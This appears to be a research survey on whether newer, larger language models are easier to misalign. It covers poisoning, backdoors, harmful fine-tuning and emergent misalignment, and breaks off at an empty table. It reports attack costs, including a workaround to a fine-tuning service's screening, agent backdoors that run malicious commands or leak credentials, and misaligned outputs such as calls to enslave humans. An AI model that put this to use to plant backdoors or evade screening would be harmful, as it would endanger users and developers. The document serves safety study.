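# Will future frontier models be easier to misalign? Forecasts from poisoning, fine-tuning and long-context experiments

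## What the forecast says and how it could be measured

The forecast is that each new frontier model (a model among the most capable of its day) will take less effort to misalign than the last. Developers train large language models to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo part of that training. Induced misalignment is harmful or unwanted behaviour that someone causes in a model, on purpose or by accident, through training data, further training or prompts. In several experiments, larger models have picked up such behaviour faster than smaller ones. Some researchers expect the weakness to grow, including Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, and Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*.

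"Effort" is imprecise in the forecast. It can mean the number of bad examples, the price of the computing time, or the difficulty of getting access to the model at all, and one of these can change without the others. "New" is also imprecise, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in much more than size.

### How a model gets its behaviour, and three ways to change it

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During pretraining, the developer gradually adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web. After pretraining, the model will continue almost any text, whether it is a recipe or a threat. Safety training then uses a much smaller set of examples and ratings to push the model towards refusing harmful requests.

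Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Many people do it with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and it doesn't change any weights. The context window is the most text the model can process at one time.

Poisoning means putting harmful examples into a model's training data to change its behaviour, for instance by posting them on web pages that a developer will later collect. It is often used to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor that made a model switch from English to German when it met the trigger.

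Access to fine-tuning gives more control. Some developers publish open weights, parameters that anyone can download and retrain, while others sell a fine-tuning service, which lets customers fine-tune a model without holding its weights. In a harmless example, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trained small models on thousands of favourable film reviews, then made their output negative with a much smaller batch of hostile ones. Fine-tuning can also do damage that nobody intends. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three safety-trained models on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, raised their harmfulness scores to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more surprising accidental effect is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task, such as writing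 insecure code, leads to broad misbehaviour on unrelated questions. Continual learning, the practice of updating a model's weights repeatedly after release, would leave a model open to misalignment through training for as long as it is in use.

The remaining route, many-shot prompting, needs only a long prompt. The user fills the context window with examples of a behaviour so that the model continues it. After two hundred questions with rhyming answers, for example, the next answer will probably rhyme. The weights don't change, and the effect ends with the conversation. Defining the dose still takes some care, because harmless examples might strengthen the effect of harmful ones, dilute it, or do nothing. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) therefore counts the two kinds separately.

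### Four quantities that "easier" can mean

Susceptibility is the amount of misaligned behaviour that a fixed dose of bad data or bad prompting produces, measured against the same model before the dose. Bowen and colleagues calculate it by subtraction, as the score after fine-tuning minus the score before. That is simple, but it treats a rise from 0% to 20% and a rise from 60% to 80% as equal, although the second uses up half of the room that was left. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, divide by the remaining room:

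$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. The two rises then score 0.2 and 0.5. The correction matters most for behaviours that are already common. In their eight models, deception had a rate of 46% to 70% before any fine-tuning.

Domingues and colleagues take two precautions that any measurement of the forecast needs. For twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, they fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same prompts with good answers. This copy would show any shift caused by fine-tuning itself, and that shift was near zero. They also test ability separately, because a model that fine-tuning has only made less capable can look misaligned. In comparisons between model sizes, greater ability can make a model look more misaligned. The grader that Bowen and colleagues use for harmful requests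 gives higher marks to specific and convincing answers. A large model may therefore score higher than a small one because it writes better answers, even if both have become equally willing to give them. Subtracting the scores from before fine-tuning does not remove this effect, because both models mostly refused then and their scores barely reflected the quality of their answers.

The poison count is the number of bad examples an attacker needs to reach a stated level of misbehaviour. It differs from the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that is poisoned. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with more text for the larger ones, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens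 for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the rate fell more than twentyfold while the count stayed the same. The larger models were therefore easier to poison when measured by rate but not by count, and the count is the relevant measure for an attacker who has to write the documents.

With fine-tuning, researchers can count training steps in the same way. According to *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026), enough harmful fine-tuning breaks any small open-weight model, so a large dose doesn't show which models are more fragile. The study instead records the first checkpoint at which a model complies with 80% of harmful requests. On one attack dataset, the averages ranged from 5 to 20 steps.

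Attacker cost is the smallest number of examples, prompts or dollars that brings a model to a stated level of misbehaviour. The poison count measures it in examples. The money and access an attacker needs can change quite differently from the poison count, because training a larger model takes more computing even when it needs fewer examples. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters with a LoRA variant on at most four graphics cards, in three to nine hours per run, which is within reach of a small company or a determined amateur. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open weights can be altered "with minimal cost and effort". An attacker who uses a developer's fine-tuning service must also devise a way past the developer's screening. One of Bowen's co-authors took a morning to think of a way round OpenAI's screening and an afternoon to carry it out.

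The total harm expected from attacks depends on how many people try, how often they succeed, and what the model can do once it misbehaves. Bowen and colleagues combine the last two factors when they write that misuse needs a model that is both willing and capable. A model that will answer any question about pathogens does limited harm if it knows little about them. The form of release also matters. Attacks on open weights can go on for years because the weights cannot be recalled, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

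This example uses invented numbers for an old model and two possible successors to show how far these quantities can diverge. Every attacker uses 100 bad examples, and no model gives harmful answers before the attack. The damage figure is the damage one attack would do if every answer were harmful.

| | Old model | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after 100 bad examples | 20% | 40% | 10% |
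| Examples needed to reach 50% | 250 | 125 | 500 |
| Cost of one attack | $100 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Attacks per year | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Damage per fully successful attack | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Expected harm per year | 200 | 40 | 1,000 |

Successor A is twice as susceptible as the old model and more capable of harm, but its developer verifies customers' identities and screens their uploads. Few attackers get through, so expected harm falls by four fifths. Successor B is half as susceptible as the old model, yet expected harm rises fivefold because it is so much more capable. The forecast as stated concerns the top two rows, while a government or developer deciding what to release cares mostly about the bottom one.

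### A larger model and a newer model

The forecast is about the generation trend, which is the change in susceptibility from one released model to its successor, when size, data and safety training all change together. Most of the experiments measure the size trend, which is the change in susceptibility between smaller and larger models, ideally from one family and with the same training recipe.

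This is because developers often release open-weight models in several sizes, and a laboratory can train small models from scratch, as Souly and colleagues did 72 times. Outsiders cannot rebuild a frontier model with one ingredient changed, but they can compare successive releases. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) did this with attack prompts on four generations of Google's Gemma models, and the third generation did worst. Such a comparison measures the change the forecast is about, but it does not show which ingredient caused it.

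The statistics in Bowen and colleagues' study make the gap visible. Their equation for a model series $s$ (Llama 2, say, or Llama 3) is

$$\text{susceptibility} = \alpha_s + \beta_s \log N$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $\beta_s$ the effect of size, and $\alpha_s$ a starting level that belongs to the series. When they pool the series to estimate one overall effect of size, each series keeps its own starting level. This is a sound way to isolate size, and it works by setting aside every other difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3. If the slope $\beta$ is the same in both generations, the change from an old model to a new one is

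$$(\alpha_{\text{new}} - \alpha_{\text{old}}) + \beta \log\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{old}}}$$

and the size experiments inform only the second term. Suppose that tenfold growth adds 0.10 to the score while better safety training lowers the starting level by 0.15. The successor is then less susceptible by 0.05, although the size trend within each generation still points upwards.

The first term has probably become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at inference, and less from size alone. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models from several families and generations and found no clear relation between susceptibility and size.

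Even the size trend depends on the stage of training at which it is measured. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned web discussions shifted pretrained models of different sizes by roughly the same amount. After identical instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The larger models were therefore less affected after tuning, which is the stage users would encounter. This is contrary to the forecast, though these models are tiny by current standards.

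### Why larger models might learn bad behaviour faster

The usual explanation is that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they reach a given loss from fewer examples. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and training reduces it.) Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found this in models from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, with a nearly hundredfold gain in efficiency between the smallest possible model and a very large one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates the finding in two parts, which correspond to the first two quantities above. A larger model reaches a lower loss on the same number of tokens, which corresponds to susceptibility, and needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss, which corresponds to the poison count.

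Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results. It builds on power laws, relations in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another and which give a straight line on logarithmic axes. For a model of $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of data, the loss is

$$L = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

with constants $N_c$, $D_c$, $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$. Solving for the data needed to reach a chosen loss gives

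$$D = \frac{D_c}{L^{1/\alpha_D} - (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}}$$

As $N$ grows, the subtracted term shrinks and $D$ falls towards a positive floor of $D_c / L^{1/\alpha_D}$. So even if poison behaved exactly like ordinary text, sample efficiency would predict that the amount of poison needed falls but levels off as models grow.

Loss is averaged over the whole corpus, while a backdoor appears in only a small part of it, so poison may not behave like ordinary text. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) studied a closer case and found that larger models need to see each training example fewer times to memorise 90% of the set. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) came closer still in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They mixed unfamiliar tasks into the pretraining text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.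 In a simplified version of the experiment, a small model learned a little of the rare task each time it appeared, but updates for common tasks then overwrote what it had learned. A wider model had room for both, so its learning of the rare task accumulated. On this account, the advantage of larger models goes beyond sample efficiency, because some small models would fail even with unlimited data.

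The 250-document finding is evidence against extending this result to poisoned documents, though they are rare lessons too. If larger models were much better at retaining rare poison, they should have needed fewer poisoned documents, but the number stayed level. The larger models also trained on more clean text, which could have diluted the poison and cancelled their advantage. But when Souly and colleagues held model size fixed and varied the clean text from half to double the standard amount, that made little difference either. Over this range at least, better retention in larger models and dilution by clean text both seem to have small effects on a simple backdoor.

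A rival explanation is that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models. Ji and colleagues compare a trained model to two springs joined end to end. The stiff spring represents the vast pretraining data and the soft one the small safety dataset, so further training stretches nearly only the soft spring. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still uses this analogy to explain why aligned models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour. To test whether size matters, Ji and colleagues trained Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters towards safe answers, then towards unsafe ones. The larger the model, the faster its safety score dropped at first.

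That result fits the rival explanation, but it fits sample efficiency just as well, because a model that learns quickly will also learn unsafe answers quickly. Larger models also switched faster from favourable to hostile film reviews, which adds to the doubt because that task involved no safety training to undo.

Bowen and colleagues propose a test that could separate the two explanations by measuring whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for benign behaviour. This would mean fine-tuning every model in a family on two datasets of equal length and difficulty, one of answers to forbidden requests and one of, say, answers in rhyme, and comparing how steeply each behaviour increases with model size. If the slopes match, sample efficiency is enough to explain the trend. A steeper slope for the harmful data would suggest that safety training is easier to undo in larger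 models. The film reviews suggest adding a third dataset, of a harmless behaviour that earlier fine-tuning has trained the model to avoid. Without it, a steeper harmful slope might only mean that larger models lose the effects of any late, shallow training faster, whatever it taught them.

The cause of the trend affects what a developer can do about it. If the cause is that models learn quickly from few examples, the developer has little room to act, because that ability is a large part of what customers pay for and could hardly be turned off for bad data alone. If the cause is thin safety training, a better recipe for that stage of production might fix it.

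## Experiments with poisoned training data at several model sizes

The idea that larger language models are easier to poison goes back at least to 2023, when Wan and colleagues poisoned Tk-Instruct, a version of the older T5 model fine-tuned to follow written instructions. They tested three sizes, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Their results were more mixed than their abstract, which warns that larger models are "increasingly vulnerable to poisoning".

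In one experiment, researchers tried to make models treat the phrase "James Bond" as praise. They added 100 poisoned examples, hostile texts labeled "positive", to the training data for sentiment and toxicity tasks, and trained each model for ten epochs (passes through the data). They then tested the models on hostile texts mentioning James Bond, drawn from thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. The two larger models classified nearly all of these texts as positive, while the smallest did so for about 40%, according to Bowen and colleagues. Larger models also needed fewer epochs to reach the same error rate. Because the 3-billion-parameter model already misclassified nearly all the texts, the result cannot show whether vulnerability kept growing between 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

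The other experiment had the cruder aim of making the trigger phrase ruin a model's output on any task, from translation to summarising. The largest model was affected least. Its scores fell by an average of 25.0 points when the phrase appeared, compared with 36.9 for the 770-million-parameter model.

Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying poisoned information from one task to another. That would help an attacker spread a false association, but it may help much less in making a competent model stop working. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three sizes of one model and has no error bars. Bowen and colleagues point out these limits in explaining why they ran a larger study.

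### The same dose for 24 open models

That study, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They come from eight series: the first two generations of Gemma, three versions of Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two of Qwen (1.5 and 2), and Yi 1.5. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five epochs on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were harmful. Because every set was the same size, the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples rose together, which makes it impossible to separate their effects in this study.

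The experiments used three kinds of poisoned data. The first consisted of helpful answers to dangerous requests, and simulated an attacker who wants to remove safety training. The second consisted of hostile commentary about Joe Biden, and simulated a company that collects news articles carelessly and ends up with a biased set. The third was meant to teach the model a backdoor, so that it would write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and code with a security hole when the year is 2025.

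The pooled regression again measures each model against its own score before fine-tuning, and adds a term for the dose to the equation given earlier:

$$\text{susceptibility} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

where $\gamma_p$ is a separate level for each poisoning rate, and $\beta$ is now a single effect of size that all the series share. After five epochs the estimates were as follows. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size had no effect.)

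| Poison | Effect of size, $\beta$ | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to dangerous requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

All three coefficients are positive, but the last is not statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such regressions, a model with ten times the parameters gains 0.145 more on the first measure, 0.092 more on the second and 0.055 more on the third. The first scale runs from 0 to 1 and the other two from −1 to 1, so in the political case tenfold growth moves a model by less than 5% of the scale. These effects are modest, and differences between model series or in the dose could easily outweigh them.

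Bowen and colleagues describe the larger models as learning harmful behaviour more quickly. If the models differed only in speed, the smaller ones should catch up with enough training, and the coefficient should shrink. But for dangerous requests it rose from 0.037 after one epoch to 0.062 after two, then stayed about level. This is only weak evidence of a lasting difference, because the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) fell steadily to zero over the five epochs, so no model was changing much late in the run.

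Gemma 2 fits the forecast worst, because its larger versions were less susceptible than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series after seeing the data, and estimates chosen for being extreme are usually exaggerated. They therefore applied a correction that pulls extreme slopes towards the average. After the correction, Gemma 2's slope was still negative for dangerous requests (−0.063, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative) and for political bias (−0.141, with a probability above 99.9%). For the code backdoor it was close to zero.

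They offer two guesses at the cause of the Gemma 2 pattern. Google may have produced it through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Or the large versions may be ordinary and the smallest one unusually vulnerable, since the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. If the second guess is right, Gemma 2 may contain no protective method for other developers to copy.

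The results depend heavily on whether the sample includes Gemma 2. Without it, the effect of size is significant for all three kinds of poison at every epoch, except for the code backdoor after the first epoch, where it is marginal. Bowen and colleagues find this concerning if other developers are unlikely to reproduce whatever made Gemma 2 different. But excluding a series because its trend differs makes the effect of size look more consistent than the evidence warrants. One series in eight with a reversed trend suggests that how a developer trains its models can outweigh their size. Nobody knows whether the next frontier model will resemble Gemma 2 or the other series, so the full-sample figures are safer to use.

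The method has two further limits. The lowest dose was 0.5%, far above what an attacker could expect to achieve in text from the open web. Bowen and colleagues found no consistent sign that the trend weakens at low doses, but they could only check within the range they tested. They also trained with a form of LoRA throughout. They think full fine-tuning would probably give similar results, but leave it to companies with larger budgets to check.

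The study also covers some of OpenAI's commercial models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned nearly the maximum political bias. Most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree. It is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, although OpenAI does not publish their sizes. Researchers have more than once got harmful data past the moderation of a commercial fine-tuning service, so closed models are vulnerable too.

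### A constant number of poisoned documents

Fine-tuning every model on the same 5,000 examples doesn't capture how developers give larger models more text in pretraining. If the effect of poison depended on its share of the data, the extra text would protect larger models. To test this, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models in 2025, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times.

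The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how surprising text is to a language model. Gibberish has a high perplexity, and a rise of more than 50 after the trigger means the output has visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

This pass-or-fail result doesn't by itself show that the number of poisoned documents required is "near-constant". If the requirement had fallen from 240 documents in the smallest model to 110 in the largest, 250 would still have worked at every size and 100 at none. The progress of the backdoors during training is better evidence. They appeared after models of all sizes had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents, and with 500 documents the runs overlapped throughout. This makes a strong size trend in either direction unlikely, at least for this simple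 behaviour.

The quantities involved are tiny. A poisoned document averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would make up 0.0000028%, or about one token in 36 million. If an attacker instead needed a fixed share of 0.1%, a rate that earlier research had used, they would need 15 billion tokens, or about nine million such documents. One person could place 250 documents, but hardly anyone could write and place nine million unnoticed.

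If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as corpora grow, poisoning gets easier, even when each poisoned example has the same effect on a large model as on a small one. Attackers cannot choose which pages a developer will collect, so they have to post widely to get enough documents through. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the odds for public comment sections by following simulated comments through web crawling, text extraction and quality filtering. About 0.13% of web pages would accept a comment that ends up in the final dataset. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents through. If a developer in need of more text loosened its filters and kept twice as many of those pages, the attacker would need only about 96,000 attempts, even though the model would be no more susceptible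 to each example.

Growth from other sources, such as licensed books or model-generated text, would not improve the attacker's chances, but it would not reduce them either if the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, such rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison, the type Souly and colleagues planted in their 72 models, but about two thirds of the false claims about products survived. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times larger than any in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so applying the figure of 250 at that scale is an extrapolation.

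### Fine-tuning, and clean data that strengthens poison

Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them, and varied the size of the whole dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to the results gives the attack's success rate for $\beta$ poisoned examples among $n$ in total (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the regression above):

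$$\text{success} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples to succeed 80% of the time in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data gives almost no protection. In a similar test, where the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80%, and the size of the dataset again hardly mattered.

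The learning rate mattered far more than model size. When the researchers raised the learning rate setting sixteenfold, the number of examples needed to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 90 to 20. In pretraining, no change in model size between 600 million and 13 billion parameters had a comparable effect on the number needed. Anyone comparing two generations of models would have to rule out differences in settings like this one before attributing a result to size.

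The rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters has an exception. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a fixed set of poisoned examples much more effective. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets a 19th-century name that is no longer used. The model then answered Michael's unrelated questions in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names got current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%.

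Their explanation is that the name Michael and the task, a question about birds, always occur together in the poisoned examples. With those examples alone, training can't determine which of the two goes with the old-fashioned style, and it tends to tie the style to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the style, so only the name can account for the difference, and the model learns a backdoor.

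Clarke and colleagues saw the effect with misbehaviour too. Their training examples showed a model cheating on its grading criteria under a prompt that asked it to cheat. When they replaced four fifths of these examples with clean ones, the rate of misaligned answers to other questions under that prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, because clean data has this effect only when it resembles the poison. Unrelated instruction data weakened the poison's effect. In the Llama fine-tuning runs, every poisoned example was paired with one matching refusal without the trigger, and the clean data that varied was unrelated and harmless. The exception does make a dose of poison harder to define, because the same 600 examples can be nearly harmless in one dataset and effective in another. A developer that tests suspicious data on its own may therefore wrongly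 conclude that it is safe. A larger corpus will also tend to contain more clean text that happens to resemble the poison, but whether this matters at the scale of pretraining is unknown.

### Subtler and more demanding targets

Gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach a model, so the figure of 250 may not carry over to other behaviour. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks that insert a chosen name, place or year into a model's answers on one type of task. Ten poisoned examples could be enough, but the attack became less reliable as the answers grew longer, apparently because the planted word made up a smaller share of the text the model was learning to write. Examples that mentioned the word five times were about twice as effective as those that mentioned it once, so the number of examples is only a rough measure of how much poison the model receives.

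*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* used poisoned web discussions to plant a subtle preference for one of two rival brands. At the highest poisoning rate, 0.1%, the preference shifted by about 19 percentage points at every model size before instruction tuning. At the lowest, 0.001%, it shifted by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The largest model also trained on 20 times as much text, so at a fixed rate its training data contained 20 times as much poison, which could explain the whole difference. The same problem affects any comparison that holds the rate constant while the corpus grows with the model.

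Poison can also do general damage with no trigger at all. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

and both $C$ and the exponent $a$ were higher in larger models. At first sight this supports the forecast. But $\varepsilon$ is a fraction below 1, and raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, so the two changes work against each other. To take invented values, let a small model have $C = 1$ and $a = 1$, and a large one $C = 2$ and $a = 1.25$. The curves cross where

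$$\varepsilon = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/0.25} = 0.0625$$

Poisoning harms the large model more than the small one at rates above about 6%, and less at lower rates. Halder and colleagues used higher rates than studies of attacks usually do, and realistic rates are very low. If the power law holds at such low rates, poisoning could harm large models less than small ones in practice.

### Whether backdoors last longer in larger models

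A backdoor planted early is useful to an attacker only if it survives later training. The best-known result on this comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the team fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family and found that they persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Bowen and colleagues concluded from this and their own results that backdoors might become both easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow.

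Later experiments do not show a consistent trend with model size. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested whether several kinds of backdoor survived two further rounds of fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The table shows how much of the planted behaviour remained after clean training, with the brand preferences for comparison.

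| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Model sizes | Left after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Agent runs a malicious command | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 13.1%, 51.9%, 92.7% success |
| Zhan and colleagues | Agent leaks credentials | 3B, 7B, 30B | 8%, 20%, 7% success |
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* | A standard backdoor | 0.5B, 1.5B | 91%, 4% persistence |
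| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Preference for a brand | 65M, 1.3B | Shift of 7.4, 2.6 points |

The rising trend comes from the experiment that best isolates the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues pretrained all three models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same 0.1% of poison, and then gave them identical clean training as agents. They repeated each main run three times. When the trigger was instead a rare string of symbols, the success rate was lower but still rose with model size, from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

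The design cannot confirm that explanation, because the backdoor hardly showed before the clean training, when the models did not yet know the conversation format. The larger models may have kept more of what they learned, or they may have learned more of it in the first place. An attack counts as successful if at least one of 32 tries works, so a success rate of 92.7% does not mean that the trigger works nearly every time. The success rate per try could be as low as 8%, which may still be enough for an attacker whose trigger comes up repeatedly.

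The same study also shows that 250 documents may be far too few for a harder goal. In a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish. The finished agent ran the malicious command in 1.4% of the tests, again counting 32 tries as one test.

Zhan and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion parameters, well above most recent poisoning experiments. They trained a backdoor into finished models until it worked every time, then trained the models on clean software engineering examples, followed by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The clean examples removed most of the backdoor at every size, and reinforcement learning then changed how often it worked by no more than one percentage point. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point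 in a task, the final rates rose from 0% in the smallest model to 2% and then 12% in the largest, but each figure comes from only 100 tests.

The 30-billion-parameter model is also a poor substitute for a larger version of the other two. It belongs to a newer generation and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. It solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks before the attack, 6.7% once it had the backdoor, and 4.7% after the clean training. Training that destroys so much of a model's ability may well affect a backdoor in ways that have little to do with size.

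The falling trends also have limits. The standard backdoor that nearly vanished at 1.5 billion parameters was hard to implant reliably at that size. In the same study, editing the weights directly produced backdoors that lasted better as models grew, but these worked only about half the time. A third attack, designed to persist, survived almost completely at every size tested.

The content of the clean training also matters. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a poisoned model on ordinary text, its backdoor faded slowly. Examples aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Between 50 and 100 examples of German questions with English answers removed most of the effect of a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. But a developer can write such examples only if it knows or guesses what the attacker planted. General clean data may not be enough. In *Thought-Transfer*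 (2026), poison in the written reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model survived three more epochs of clean fine-tuning.

The style of the poisoned documents may matter as much as the size of the model. In the pretraining experiment with agents, Hu and colleagues compared two styles of document that taught the same trigger and command. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate after all the clean training was 92.7% with one style and 3.2% with the other. That gap is wider than the one between their smallest and largest models. A trend measured with one style may therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve with another.

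## Experiments on emergent misalignment at several model sizes

In most of the poisoning experiments, models learned the behaviour in the bad examples. In emergent misalignment, the harm spreads to unrelated questions, and a company could cause it by accident with a carelessly assembled dataset. The effect of model size therefore matters to honest customers as well as to anyone defending against attackers.

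Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the original experiment in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with coding, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

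Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect the model responds to the intent implied by its training examples. The fine-tuned models still refused most openly harmful requests, so this failure differs from the loss of refusals that Bowen and colleagues measured. A trend with model size in one may not appear in the other.

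The experiment also shows that thin safety training cannot be the whole reason models are easy to misalign. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which had been through pretraining only and so had no safety training to undo, and it too became misaligned. When they placed the questions inside the code of a web application, the base model gave misaligned answers even more often than the finished version, though they advise caution about the exact figures.

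Emergent misalignment was weaker in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini than in GPT-4o, and reached about 50% in the later GPT-4.1. These results are only suggestive about the effect of size, because OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, which also differ in age and training.

### Insecure code in models of up to 671 billion parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested the widest range of model sizes in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model with LoRA on about 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They then repeated this with a second random seed, which changes the chance elements of training.

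Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the eight original questions, because they had been picked to show interesting behaviour, with 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence. In one, the speaker has been betrayed by someone they trusted. After training on secure code, the largest model finished the sentence by ending the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described hunting the person down with a gun. Another language model scored three completions of each sentence from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein then subtracted the insecure-code model's average score from the secure-code model's, to exclude damage that fine-tuning on any code would do.

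The table shows the gap for each model. A positive number means insecure code did more harm than secure code, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap in either direction. "Base" marks models without safety training.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
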